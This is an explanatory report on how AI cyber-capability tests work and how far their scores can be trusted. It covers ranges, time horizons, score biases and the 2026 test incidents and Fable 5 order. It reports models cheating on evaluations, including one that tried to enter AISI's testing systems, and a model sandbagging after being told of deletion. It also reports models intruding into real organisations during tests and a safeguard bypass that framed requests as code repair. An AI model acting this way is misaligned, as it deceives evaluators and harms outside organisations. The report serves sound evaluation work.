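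Range scores depend on how much computing the testers pay for. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the paper on these two ranges, compares seven models and finds that each tenfold increase in computing adds about the same amount of progress, with no sign of a limit. The cost of a run also differs between models. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to The Decoder, and $1.19 with the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 runs with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus.

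The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no defenders, and setting off an alarm had no consequences for the model. AISI had also planted a weak route through The Last Ones. Zero Energy, AISI's newest range, is harder, with stronger security controls and no planted route. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The model starts without login details and has to gain administrative control of the research part of the network. AISI spent five months on the range. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

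AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported the outcome on 1 December. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives the median times and costs:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

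The models had no human help and no instructions beyond the goal. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". The five hours in that headline come from the fastest run, which cost about $50. The median run took three times as long. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the time it takes to build a test is no evidence of how long a human attacker would need to pass it, though some coverage compared the five hours with the five months spent building the range.

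Zero Energy had automated defences but nobody watching for intruders. It was smaller than most company networks, with no cloud services or real users. AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections for technical reasons, and the software lacked patches released from September 2026 onwards. A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, so they began much like an attacker who already had a foothold.

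The result is still strong evidence that a current model can take over a carefully secured network by itself if it starts with some access inside and nobody is monitoring the network. It doesn't show that the model could get in from outside or avoid detection. AISI plans to test outside and inside starting points separately in the next version. AISI calls the results a floor because better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve them.

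The result also supports OpenAI's earlier decision to rate GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published that rating on 17 November in the model's system card, a safety document. AISI tested a pre-release version with the cyber safeguards off. OpenAI says it launched the model with tighter safeguards and reserves a more permissive version for approved security users.

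The 1 December results cover only OpenAI's models, so they can't show how Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 or Google's Gemini 4 compares. A week later, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared those two models on three new ranges with better security than the earlier ones. They did about equally well, and neither completed AISI's hardest range. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so anyone could download a model with this level of ability about five months after Anthropic restricted it to vetted users. In July, AISI and CAISI had found that the earlier Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models.

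### Searches of live software

The most realistic automated tests use current products without planted flaws. Any vulnerability the model finds is new, so the testers have to practise coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maker privately and publishing the details only after a fix or a deadline. The maker's response gives outsiders an unusually good check, because the maker has every reason to dismiss a false alarm. But until the details are published, outsiders have only a general description of the vulnerability.

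A count of new flaws is hard to turn into a success rate because nobody knows how many flaws there were to find. The security company Irregular avoids this problem in its FrontierCyber test by giving the model 226 specific objectives that a tester can verify. Depending on the objective, the model may need to find a new vulnerability or exploit a known one in a realistic setup.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra met 86 of the objectives and GPT-5.6 Sol met 34. Astra succeeded on 63% of the objectives that Irregular had predicted would be easy, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. The difficulty labels are only a rough guide, since Astra did better on the hard objectives than on the medium ones. Neither model met any of the "Elite" objectives, of which there were seven according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source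 Maintainers in Testing*.

During testing, GPT-6 Astra found several new flaws, including some in a widely used database system, a common browser and an up-to-date mobile device. Irregular says it is disclosing all of them to the makers. The database exploit also worked on the latest release at the time. The browser exploit worked with one of the browser's protective layers switched off, so an attacker would need a second exploit to take over an ordinary browser. The model found the flaws behind both exploits itself, which ExploitGym's tasks don't require.

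Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". In AISI's tests, the same model solved Zero Energy, which AISI also describes as a hardened network, in every run that finished. The two organisations tested different things, so anyone who warns that a model can defeat "hardened" systems needs to specify which defences were running.

Irregular also ran a set of 22 shorter tasks. Average success on the network attack tasks rose from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra, but on the tasks about evading detection it barely changed, from 51% to 52%. Zero Energy couldn't measure evasion because it had no defenders.

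### Success over repeated attempts

A model that fails once can usually try again. If it succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Here (1 − p) is the chance that one attempt fails, and (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k attempts fail. With p = 0.1 and k = 10, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. With 30 attempts it is about 96%. Two reports can therefore correctly give the same model success rates of 10% and 65% if one measures success per attempt and the other measures at least one success in ten attempts.

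Irregular's CyScenarioBench tests long attacks with many stages. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average, and at least once in 9 of the 10 scenarios.

The formula gives the wrong answer when the attempts aren't independent. Suppose a model is tested on ten tasks, and it always solves one and never solves the other nine. Its average success rate is 10%, and after ten attempts at each task it has still solved only 10% of them, but the formula predicts 65%. Testers can avoid this mistake by running each task several times and reporting the results separately.

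The most useful measure of success depends on the attack. Someone looking for a flaw in software on their own computer can try thousands of times without anyone noticing, so the chance of at least one success and the cost matter most. If each attempt costs $50 and has a 10% chance of success, a success costs $500 on average. An intruder on a network with alert staff may get only one attempt, since a failure could set off an alarm, so the success rate for a single attempt matters more.

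A perfect score over a few attempts also leaves some doubt. A model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed in 12 out of 12 attempts about 5% of the time. The Zero Energy result shows that GPT-6.2 Astra is reliable on that range, though it may still fail sometimes.

### Time horizons

Success rates from different tests are hard to compare because the tasks differ in difficulty. Time horizons use a common scale for difficulty, which is how long a skilled person needs to complete the task. A model's time horizon is usually the task length at which it succeeds in 50% of attempts.

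To estimate it, researchers time experts on a range of tasks, run the model on the same tasks and fit a curve that falls as the tasks get longer. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* applies this method, which the research organisation METR developed for software tasks, to hacking. The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and b is how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the chance is one half. A horizon of three hours doesn't mean that the model works for three hours. It may finish in minutes, or take longer than the expert would.

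Some testers define a model's time horizon by a success rate higher than 50%. If a model's odds of success halve each time the task length doubles, a 50% horizon of three hours is equivalent to an 80% horizon of 45 minutes, so readers need to know which success rate a horizon uses.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research organisation, worked with ten professional security experts to estimate cyber horizons, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In the figures Clark (2026) quotes in *Import AI 452*, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 had 50% horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours, and the horizon had doubled every 5.7 months for models released since 2024.

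AISI uses the 80% standard and allows only 2.5 million tokens per task. Under those conditions, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown about sixfold a year. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months, or growth of a little under threefold a year. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out.

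Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then went well beyond the trend, and the method began to fail. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Fitting the curve requires some failures, to show where the success rate drops. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The limit keeps the models comparable, but the results understate what they can do. AISI found that larger token budgets lengthened the measured horizons, and it allows up to 100 million tokens on its ranges.

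The human times are also imperfect, because AISI timed people on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. These horizons are good evidence that cyber capability was growing quickly up to spring 2026. They don't show how capable this autumn's models are, because the tests were already too short for the spring models.

### Who runs the tests and what they publish

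The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) describes AISI's testing team as the biggest in any government-backed AI body. AISI published a technical report on Zero Energy that covers the design, the defences, the costs and a long list of limitations. It also releases Inspect, the software it uses to run tests, for free. CAISI publishes much less of its work.

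Irregular is a private company that tests models with their developers. In its post on GPT-6 Astra, Irregular thanks OpenAI for its commitment to testing but doesn't say who paid for the work. It gives scores and general descriptions but leaves out technical details of flaws that may still be unfixed. Other developers also use Irregular. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, lists an outside cyber evaluation by Irregular next to Reflection's own. Irregular has also done research with AISI on how computing budgets affect cyber scores. Two reports about a model may therefore rely on tests by the same company, so readers who want independent confirmation need to check who ran each test.

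University researchers designed ExploitGym and its methods. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on the design, arranged access to their models and helped run some of the experiments. Several employees of these companies co-authored the paper, and Anthropic collaborated on the Mythos Preview results. The researchers describe where the tasks came from and package them so others can run them.

Developers also test their own models and choose what to put in their system cards. They know best how to get good performance out of a model, but a high score can help sell it to defenders, and a low one can make it easier to release.

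Most outsiders couldn't repeat the main results from ExploitGym or Zero Energy, even with a complete description of the method. The testers used models with their safeguards off, and only the developer can grant that access to a closed model. Anyone with enough computing power can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, and run the test.

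## How far can the test results be trusted?

Outsiders who can't repeat a test can still work out which way its score is likely to be wrong. Practice targets are usually easier than real ones, which makes models look more dangerous than they are. Testers also tend to spend less effort on a model than a determined attacker would, which has the opposite effect. Both errors can affect the same score, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

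### What makes scores too high

On most practice networks, a model can set off every alarm without being stopped. After Mythos Preview's first full takeover of a practice network, AISI said it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could beat well-defended systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. As a rough example, suppose staff have four chances to notice an intrusion, and the model gets past each one half the time, which is close to GPT-6 Astra's success rate on Irregular's evasion tasks. The model would finish unnoticed in 0.5^4, or about 6%, of attempts, even though it could score 100% on a practice network with nobody watching.

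Planted flaws also raise scores. An attacker has reason to keep searching when a test is known to contain a flaw, but a real system may have none.

Some models may have seen the answers in training. Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks, includes tasks from competitions held between 2022 and 2024, and people have since published solutions online. A model trained on a solution can repeat it, and the record of the attempt may look as if the model solved the task itself. Reflection avoided this problem by testing its Beam model on 50 unpublished tasks from Irregular, but outsiders can't inspect unpublished tasks for other faults.

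Lenient grading can also inflate a score. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the published version of ExploitGym checks that the model used the intended flaw, but OpenAI's internal version checked only for the right string. Two ExploitGym scores may therefore measure different things.

### Models that cheat on the test

AISI counts it as cheating when a model pursues its goal by going outside the task's scope or breaking its rules, whether or not it means to deceive anyone. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that all the models examined had tried to cheat in cyber evaluations, although nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

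| Model | Runs in which it tried to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

GPT-5.4's rate comes from 67 of 475 runs, so its margin of error is about three percentage points either way. The small gaps between neighbouring models therefore mean little. All the rates are lower bounds, because AISI used an AI monitor to find the attempts and it may have missed some. More capable models did not cheat more often. AISI thinks how developers train a model strongly affects how much it cheats.

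These rates count attempts to cheat, so they don't show how much cheating raised any model's score. After manual reviews, AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model cheated successfully in the results it reports. This assurance is reasonable, but it can't cover cheating that the reviewers missed.

Testers can't rely on models to report their own cheating. When AISI asked them, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Reading their written reasoning isn't enough either, because Opus 4.7 left none for 87% of its cheating actions, according to The Decoder. The extra checking slows testers down, and cheating can ruin an evaluation. AISI says cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. In another case, AISI accidentally set a task that no model could solve, and the model being tested tried to get into AISI's own testing systems. It did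 no damage, but AISI says the attempt could have worked against less secure systems.

The size of the error is clearer when cheating is left in the scores. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 Cybench tasks and audited every attempt. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks, but only 26.1% without cheating. Some models' scores were up to five times too high. Earlier audits of Cybench had found far less cheating. One found it in 0.3% of all logs, and another in 3.4% of successful attempts.

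This evidence does not justify cutting every published score by a third, because Kouremetis gave the models web search and, in the runs behind these figures, did not tell them not to look up solutions. With a strict ban and a threat of automatic failure, the share of attempts involving cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. The 26.1% is also a minimum for what the models could do honestly, because a model that looked up an answer might have succeeded without it.

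How a model cheated matters when judging the risk of attacks. Copying a published solution won't help it against a new target. But a model that breaks into a system outside the test has shown real hacking ability, even though the tester is right to give it no marks.

### What makes scores too low

A model's score depends partly on its harness, the software that connects it to its tools. Reflection ran Beam in its own general-purpose harness, which it hadn't tuned for security work, and allowed 1,000 commands per task. Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy tasks and about half of the 21 medium ones, but not the single expert task. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection acknowledges that a stronger harness could raise the score materially. Beam is open-weight, so outsiders can keep building better harnesses for it after the test.

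Small token budgets can also make a model seem less capable than it is. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks in AISI's narrow cyber suite on every attempt. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt.

Counting refusals as failures can make a model look less capable than it is. Suppose a model solves 20 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and refuses 50. Its score is 20%, but it solved 40% of the tasks it tried, and if it stopped refusing, it might solve anywhere from 20% to 70% of all the tasks. Reflection handles this well in one of its biology tests by reporting results both with and without refusals. It trained Beam to refuse some cyber requests, but it doesn't report how many of Beam's capture-the-flag failures were refusals.

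A model may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In one of Reflection's tests, the testers told Beam that having advanced knowledge would lead to its deletion, and Beam then gave wrong answers often enough for them to measure. This shows that a low score can understate a model's ability, though it doesn't show that Beam held back in its cyber tests.

Broken or impossible tasks lower every model's score. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had answered correctly before July 2026, and OpenAI says some tasks may have no known solution. If all 198 were impossible, Mythos Preview's 157 exploits would be 22% of the solvable tasks instead of 17% of the full set. Nobody has published how many tasks are impossible.

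Mythos Preview is also a case where later testing found more than the pre-release test did. In AISI's pre-release test, the model took over The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version soon did so in 6 of 10 and also completed Cooling Tower. With only ten attempts each time, the rise from 3 to 6 could be luck, but even one completion of Cooling Tower proves that the model can do it. The developer had changed the model between the tests, so the case is better evidence that results go out of date quickly than that the first test was careless. AISI similarly concludes that later versions of the same model can change its estimates without a new product launch.

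A run of failures proves much less than a success. If a model fails all n of its attempts, the highest success rate still consistent with that, at the usual 95% level, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence, assuming the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. After thirty failures, the upper limit is still nearly 10%. A claim that the model never succeeded therefore means little without the number of attempts.

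### Testing with and without safeguards

Testing a model "without safeguards" can mean two different things, because a developer's classifiers are separate from the refusals it trains into the model.

| What the testers leave on | What the score describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers and trained refusals | What an ordinary customer can get, until someone finds a jailbreak | RAND's trial with novices |
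| Trained refusals only | Roughly what someone could get after getting past the classifiers | The Anthropic evaluations that led to its 2026 incidents |
| Neither | The nearest thing to the model's full ability | The "helpful-only" versions that Anthropic sometimes tests |

AISI warns that its Zero Energy results, obtained with the cyber safeguards off, don't reflect how the models perform for the public. Quoting them as a description of ChatGPT therefore overstates what its users can do. A score obtained with safeguards on understates a model's ability if it is treated as the limit, because a jailbreak or theft of the model could remove the safeguards. For an open-weight model, the score without safeguards matters most.

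Even the instructions around a model can change its behaviour a great deal. After its July incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions. The test measures what a model tends to do, not what it can do, and an attacker who wanted the model to compromise infrastructure would write different instructions.

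Evaluating a claim about a jailbreak requires three scores on the same tasks: with safeguards on, with the jailbreak, and with safeguards off. Suppose they are 5%, 8% and 60%. The jailbreak works, but it has unlocked very little of the model's ability. If the score with the jailbreak were 55%, it would have unlocked nearly all of it. A report that gives only the 60% score shows why a jailbreak could be worrying, but not whether this one is serious.

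### Does a dangerous model have to score well?

Reflection rated Beam's cyber risk as "Limited", partly because of its middling capture-the-flag results. In its November 2026 report, the company calls strong results of this kind "necessary but not sufficient evidence of real-world offensive uplift". They are clearly not sufficient, since the tasks, as Reflection points out, don't cover keeping a foothold in a network, finding new flaws at scale or attacking hardened targets.

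The "necessary" half matters more here, because if only models with strong scores can provide uplift, a middling or weak score rules it out.

A model that can't exploit one isolated weakness, even with good tools and a large budget, is unlikely to exploit several in a row on a real network on its own. But this inference holds only if the tools were good and the budget was large, and Reflection says its own harness could have been stronger.

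A model doesn't have to succeed at a task alone to provide uplift, which also depends on the people using it. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, the agent never got into the internal network alone, but most of the people who used it got results there, apparently because they supplied something the agent lacked. Capture-the-flag tasks also don't measure other ways a model might help, such as explaining an error message to a beginner or writing a convincing email to a target's staff.

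Reflection's better argument is that Beam performed about as well as comparable open-weight models on the same tasks. If so, releasing it adds little to what attackers can already download, even if a weak score doesn't prove that a model is harmless.

### What the 2026 test incidents prove

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that models under test had gained access to outside organisations' systems. OpenAI's models accessed Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes access to the systems of three unnamed organisations. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta confirmed a similar incident to Fortune.

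In these incidents, the models got into real organisations' working systems, where no examiner had planted a flaw, and nobody had directed them to those targets. A benchmark can't prove that models can do this. The incidents also weaken the objection that tests without defenders are unrealistic. Anthropic had been able to reach two of the three organisations in its account, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

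One of Anthropic's incidents also shows that a low score doesn't rule out a successful attack. It involved Claude Opus 4.7, which had solved only 7 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks in the results published that May. Anthropic says its models used basic techniques and no complex vulnerabilities. Getting into a poorly protected company is much easier than writing exploits for a browser engine, so a model can do it even if it fails at browser exploits. The OpenAI incident is stronger evidence of advanced ability, because those models found and used previously unknown flaws.

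The incidents don't show how often a model would succeed. Anthropic found six such runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but this isn't a success rate because most of the other runs never involved an attack on a real system. Siddik likewise notes that neither company's disclosures establish how often such events recur. The disclosures also don't measure uplift, since nobody compared the models with a person using ordinary tools.

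The test results are also weak evidence of how the products that customers use would behave. OpenAI's incident was driven mainly by a research model that it never released, running with reduced safeguards and a very large amount of computing power. Anthropic's models ran without their usual classifiers, and the company says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. Both companies have an interest in making these claims, and outsiders can't easily test them.

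AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 of its own runs of one cyber challenge, with internet access on and the developers' cyber classifiers off. In 10 of them, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nine of those were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5. The most serious attempts failed, in one case because a person reviewing the agent's work refused to approve it, but AISI says some failed only narrowly. This is a small sample from one unusual task, but it supports the view that scores from unmonitored networks overstate what models can do to monitored ones.

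The evidence behind these accounts varies in quality. OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a separate investigation. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion five days before OpenAI disclosed its part in it. Anthropic first counted three incidents, then found a fourth, from January 2026, in records that its first search had missed. By early August, Meta had given only a short statement and a promise of a full account.

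The Anthropic and Meta incidents aren't fully independent. According to Anthropic and The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), both happened in tests involving Irregular, and in both a setup mistake had left the models with internet access. The two cases are therefore better evidence about what models do with unexpected internet access than about how often they get it.

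The incidents led AISI to pause its riskiest cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that most testing could resume that autumn with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. AISI had allowed internet access because real attackers have it. The new limits make it harder for models to look up answers, but they may also hide some of what a model could do for an attacker, so AISI's scores from before and after the change may not be directly comparable.

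### Questions to ask about a score

- Which version of the model did the testers use, and has the developer changed it since?
- Were the classifiers on, and had anyone removed the trained refusals?
- How many failures were refusals?
- Did the testers tune the harness for security work, and was the score still rising when the budget ran out?
- Could the model have seen the solutions in training, or looked them up during the test?
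- Who checked the records for cheating, and how much did the score fall when they removed it?
- Which defences were running, and what happened if the model set off an alarm?
- How many attempts did the model get at each task, and does the score count every attempt or only the best one?
- Has anyone shown that the tasks the model failed are possible?

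## What happened when the evidence behind the Fable 5 order was examined?

In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models. The government did not publish the evidence for the order, but over the next three weeks Anthropic, an outside expert and reporters made a good part of it public. Outsiders can now compare an official warning with at least some of the evidence for it.

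### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. It had told the government about the launch several times, and the government hadn't objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

That week researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, were testing Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws by framing their requests as ordinary code repair. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, describe how the finding reached the government. Amazon told Anthropic promptly. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call scheduled about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, and added that the cyber abilities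 of all the leading models worried him. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, but doesn't report what they said.

The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat.

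At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter contained no specific details of the national security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

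The order's likely legal basis helps explain the government's silence. Export control law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence for a particular activity. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies this power as the most likely basis for the order. The department fairly regularly uses such letters to restrict exports of computer chips and doesn't publish them, but none had been as broad as this one.

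### The government's case

The administration's reasons came out mostly through social media and unnamed officials. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the fullest account in a post on 13 June, which Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the safeguards separating Fable from the cyber abilities of Mythos. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. Sacks said Amodei refused, and that the administration then issued the order "reluctantly".

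Officials also reasoned that if researchers in the United States could get past the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

The best version of the argument for the order holds regardless of how much the Amazon researchers got out of the model. Anthropic had said that Mythos-class models were too dangerous to release without safeguards. Within days of the launch, somebody had got past those safeguards in one place, and officials couldn't know how much further a determined attacker would get. An attacker might do irreversible damage while officials waited, but they could lift the order if it proved mistaken, and they did lift it 18 days later.

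This also explains why the administration singled out Anthropic. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they hadn't reached the level of Mythos. On this view, it doesn't matter that a rival's model can find the same flaws, because an attacker who gets past the rival's safeguards reaches a weaker model. Officials were judging the bypass by what it might lead to, rather than by what it had produced, as Anthropic and its defenders did.

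Both sides accept part of the claim that the government asked Anthropic to act first. They agree that officials called before the letter arrived and that Anthropic argued the bypass was minor, but disagree about how much time the company had and how willing it was to help. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking says Anthropic's opening position was that this was "not a real issue". IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* relays a Politico report that described the controls as "a last resort" after hours of begging. A senior official made much the same complaint in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. These sources are mostly unnamed and on the same side, and some of them may be the same person, so the three articles aren't independent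 confirmations.

The Amazon finding doesn't explain the whole order, because the order also covered Mythos 5. Vetted Mythos 5 users already had the abilities that Fable's safeguards were meant to block, so a bypass of Fable is a weak reason to restrict their access.

Concern about China would explain the order better. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one person familiar with the matter who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that officials hadn't raised this in the talks about the Fable bypass. But Axios reports that the administration had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos.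 A source close to Anthropic said that the organisation was a global telecom company and that Anthropic had cut off its access without any threat of export controls.

Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched. If that is right, Amazon's call triggered an order that part of the government already wanted, and a review of Amazon's finding can test only some of the reasons for the order.

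### The critics' case

Anthropic gave the research paper to Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security. Moussouris created the Pentagon's first bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, and serves on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee. She described the paper on 15 June in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*.

According to Moussouris, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. The model repaired the code, and the researchers then turned its output into scripts that test whether a repair works, which took several manual steps. Moussouris told the Washington Examiner (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026) that the paper discussed no new flaws in real code.

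Moussouris called this behaviour defensive. Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and Moussouris thought that stopping the model from helping with this would make it worse at defence.

Moussouris's description of the paper deserves more weight than the conclusion. Moussouris is well qualified to understand the paper, appeared at the time to be the only outside expert who had read it, and gave details that Amazon and the government could have contradicted. Some caution is warranted because Anthropic chose Moussouris as the reviewer, although the programmer Willison (2026) quotes Moussouris telling The Atlantic that the company wasn't paying for the review.

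Behaviour described as defensive can still help attackers, because a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. In the office building example, a thief who asks a model to fix the door software learns where the software is weak. This helps the thief only if other tools would not have found the same weakness, which depends on what those tools can do and not on how the request is worded.

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the administration to reverse the order. More than 40 people had signed it by the evening of 14 June, including security leaders at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*. The total soon reached nearly 150, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*.

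Moussouris also signed the letter, but wrote that the other signatories hadn't yet read the paper. Most of them were relying on the same few accounts of it, so the number of signatures is poor evidence of what the paper contains. The letter is better evidence of what other models could do, which the signatories knew from their own work.

The signatories claimed that several other models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus and Sonnet, and Moonshot AI's Kimi 2.7, could do what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do. Anthropic's later comparison supports this. The signatories also claimed that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "are not uniquely good" at it. The evidence for this second claim is mixed. On ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 came fairly close to Mythos Preview, but Opus 4.6 was far behind. Anthropic says that people can use Mythos 5 to find and exploit flaws more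 effectively than they can with any other model. This counts against the signatories' claim, though Anthropic has a commercial interest in saying it.

Stamos made a narrower distinction that fits the evidence better, telling Axios that Fable 5 could write a proof of concept but that turning one into a fully autonomous attack required Mythos. Stamos accepted that a proof of concept can give attackers a blueprint as well as help defenders. Stamos also said that Fable couldn't search all of a large program such as the Linux kernel for flaws on request, and that Amazon wasn't claiming it could.

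### What Anthropic said first and what it said later

In a statement on 12 June, Anthropic described a demonstration that identified "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". The company said that other public models could find them without any bypass, and that the bypasses it had seen were harmless or gave no help specific to Mythos. It also said that the government had so far given it only verbal evidence, and that it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order.

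On 30 June Anthropic published a longer account, which added that in one case the model had also produced code showing how to exploit the flaw.

This moves the finding up the ladder of claims, from identifying a vulnerability to writing a proof of concept. It is still not a working attack on a real product, but several people familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios in mid-June that those concerns centred on proofs of concept. Anyone who relied on Anthropic's first statement would have missed this.

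The omission may have been innocent, since Anthropic wrote the statement within hours of receiving the order and promised more details within a day. But it had already read the report, and the detail it left out was the one least favourable to its case. The accounts also differ slightly on what the model did. Moussouris wrote that the researchers turned the model's output into scripts by hand, whereas Anthropic says the model produced the demonstration code. These could both be true if they refer to different parts of the experiment.

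### The comparison with other models

For its account of 30 June, Anthropic gave other models the same work:

| What Fable 5 did in the Amazon report | Other models that could do it, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Identified software flaws | Many weaker models, among them Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Demonstrated how to exploit one flaw | Every model tested, among them Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and five Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, and Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8) |

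The second row lists eight models, several of them far weaker than Mythos at building exploits. One of them, Opus 4.7, had done very badly on ExploitGym, so a demonstration it can reproduce is not evidence of rare ability.

Anthropic ran this comparison itself and published only the outcome. It didn't report how many attempts each model had, whether the testers pointed the models to the right piece of code, or which safeguards were on. These are serious gaps by the standards for judging any other test score. The result is still believable, because it agrees with what Moussouris and the signatories had said two weeks earlier, and because Anthropic would have taken a considerable risk by publishing a false result when Amazon and the government had the same findings and could easily have tried them on GPT-5.5.

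Some of the flaws were already public, so the models may have learned about them in training. That would make the comparison a poor measure of skill at finding new flaws, but it doesn't matter much for uplift. If most models can point out a known flaw, an attacker gains nothing by getting Fable 5 to do it.

The comparison therefore shows that the Amazon report, as Anthropic and Moussouris describe it, contains only capabilities that attackers could have got from other models. Anthropic's proposed severity criteria would give a bypass that provides only such capabilities a low score for capability gain.

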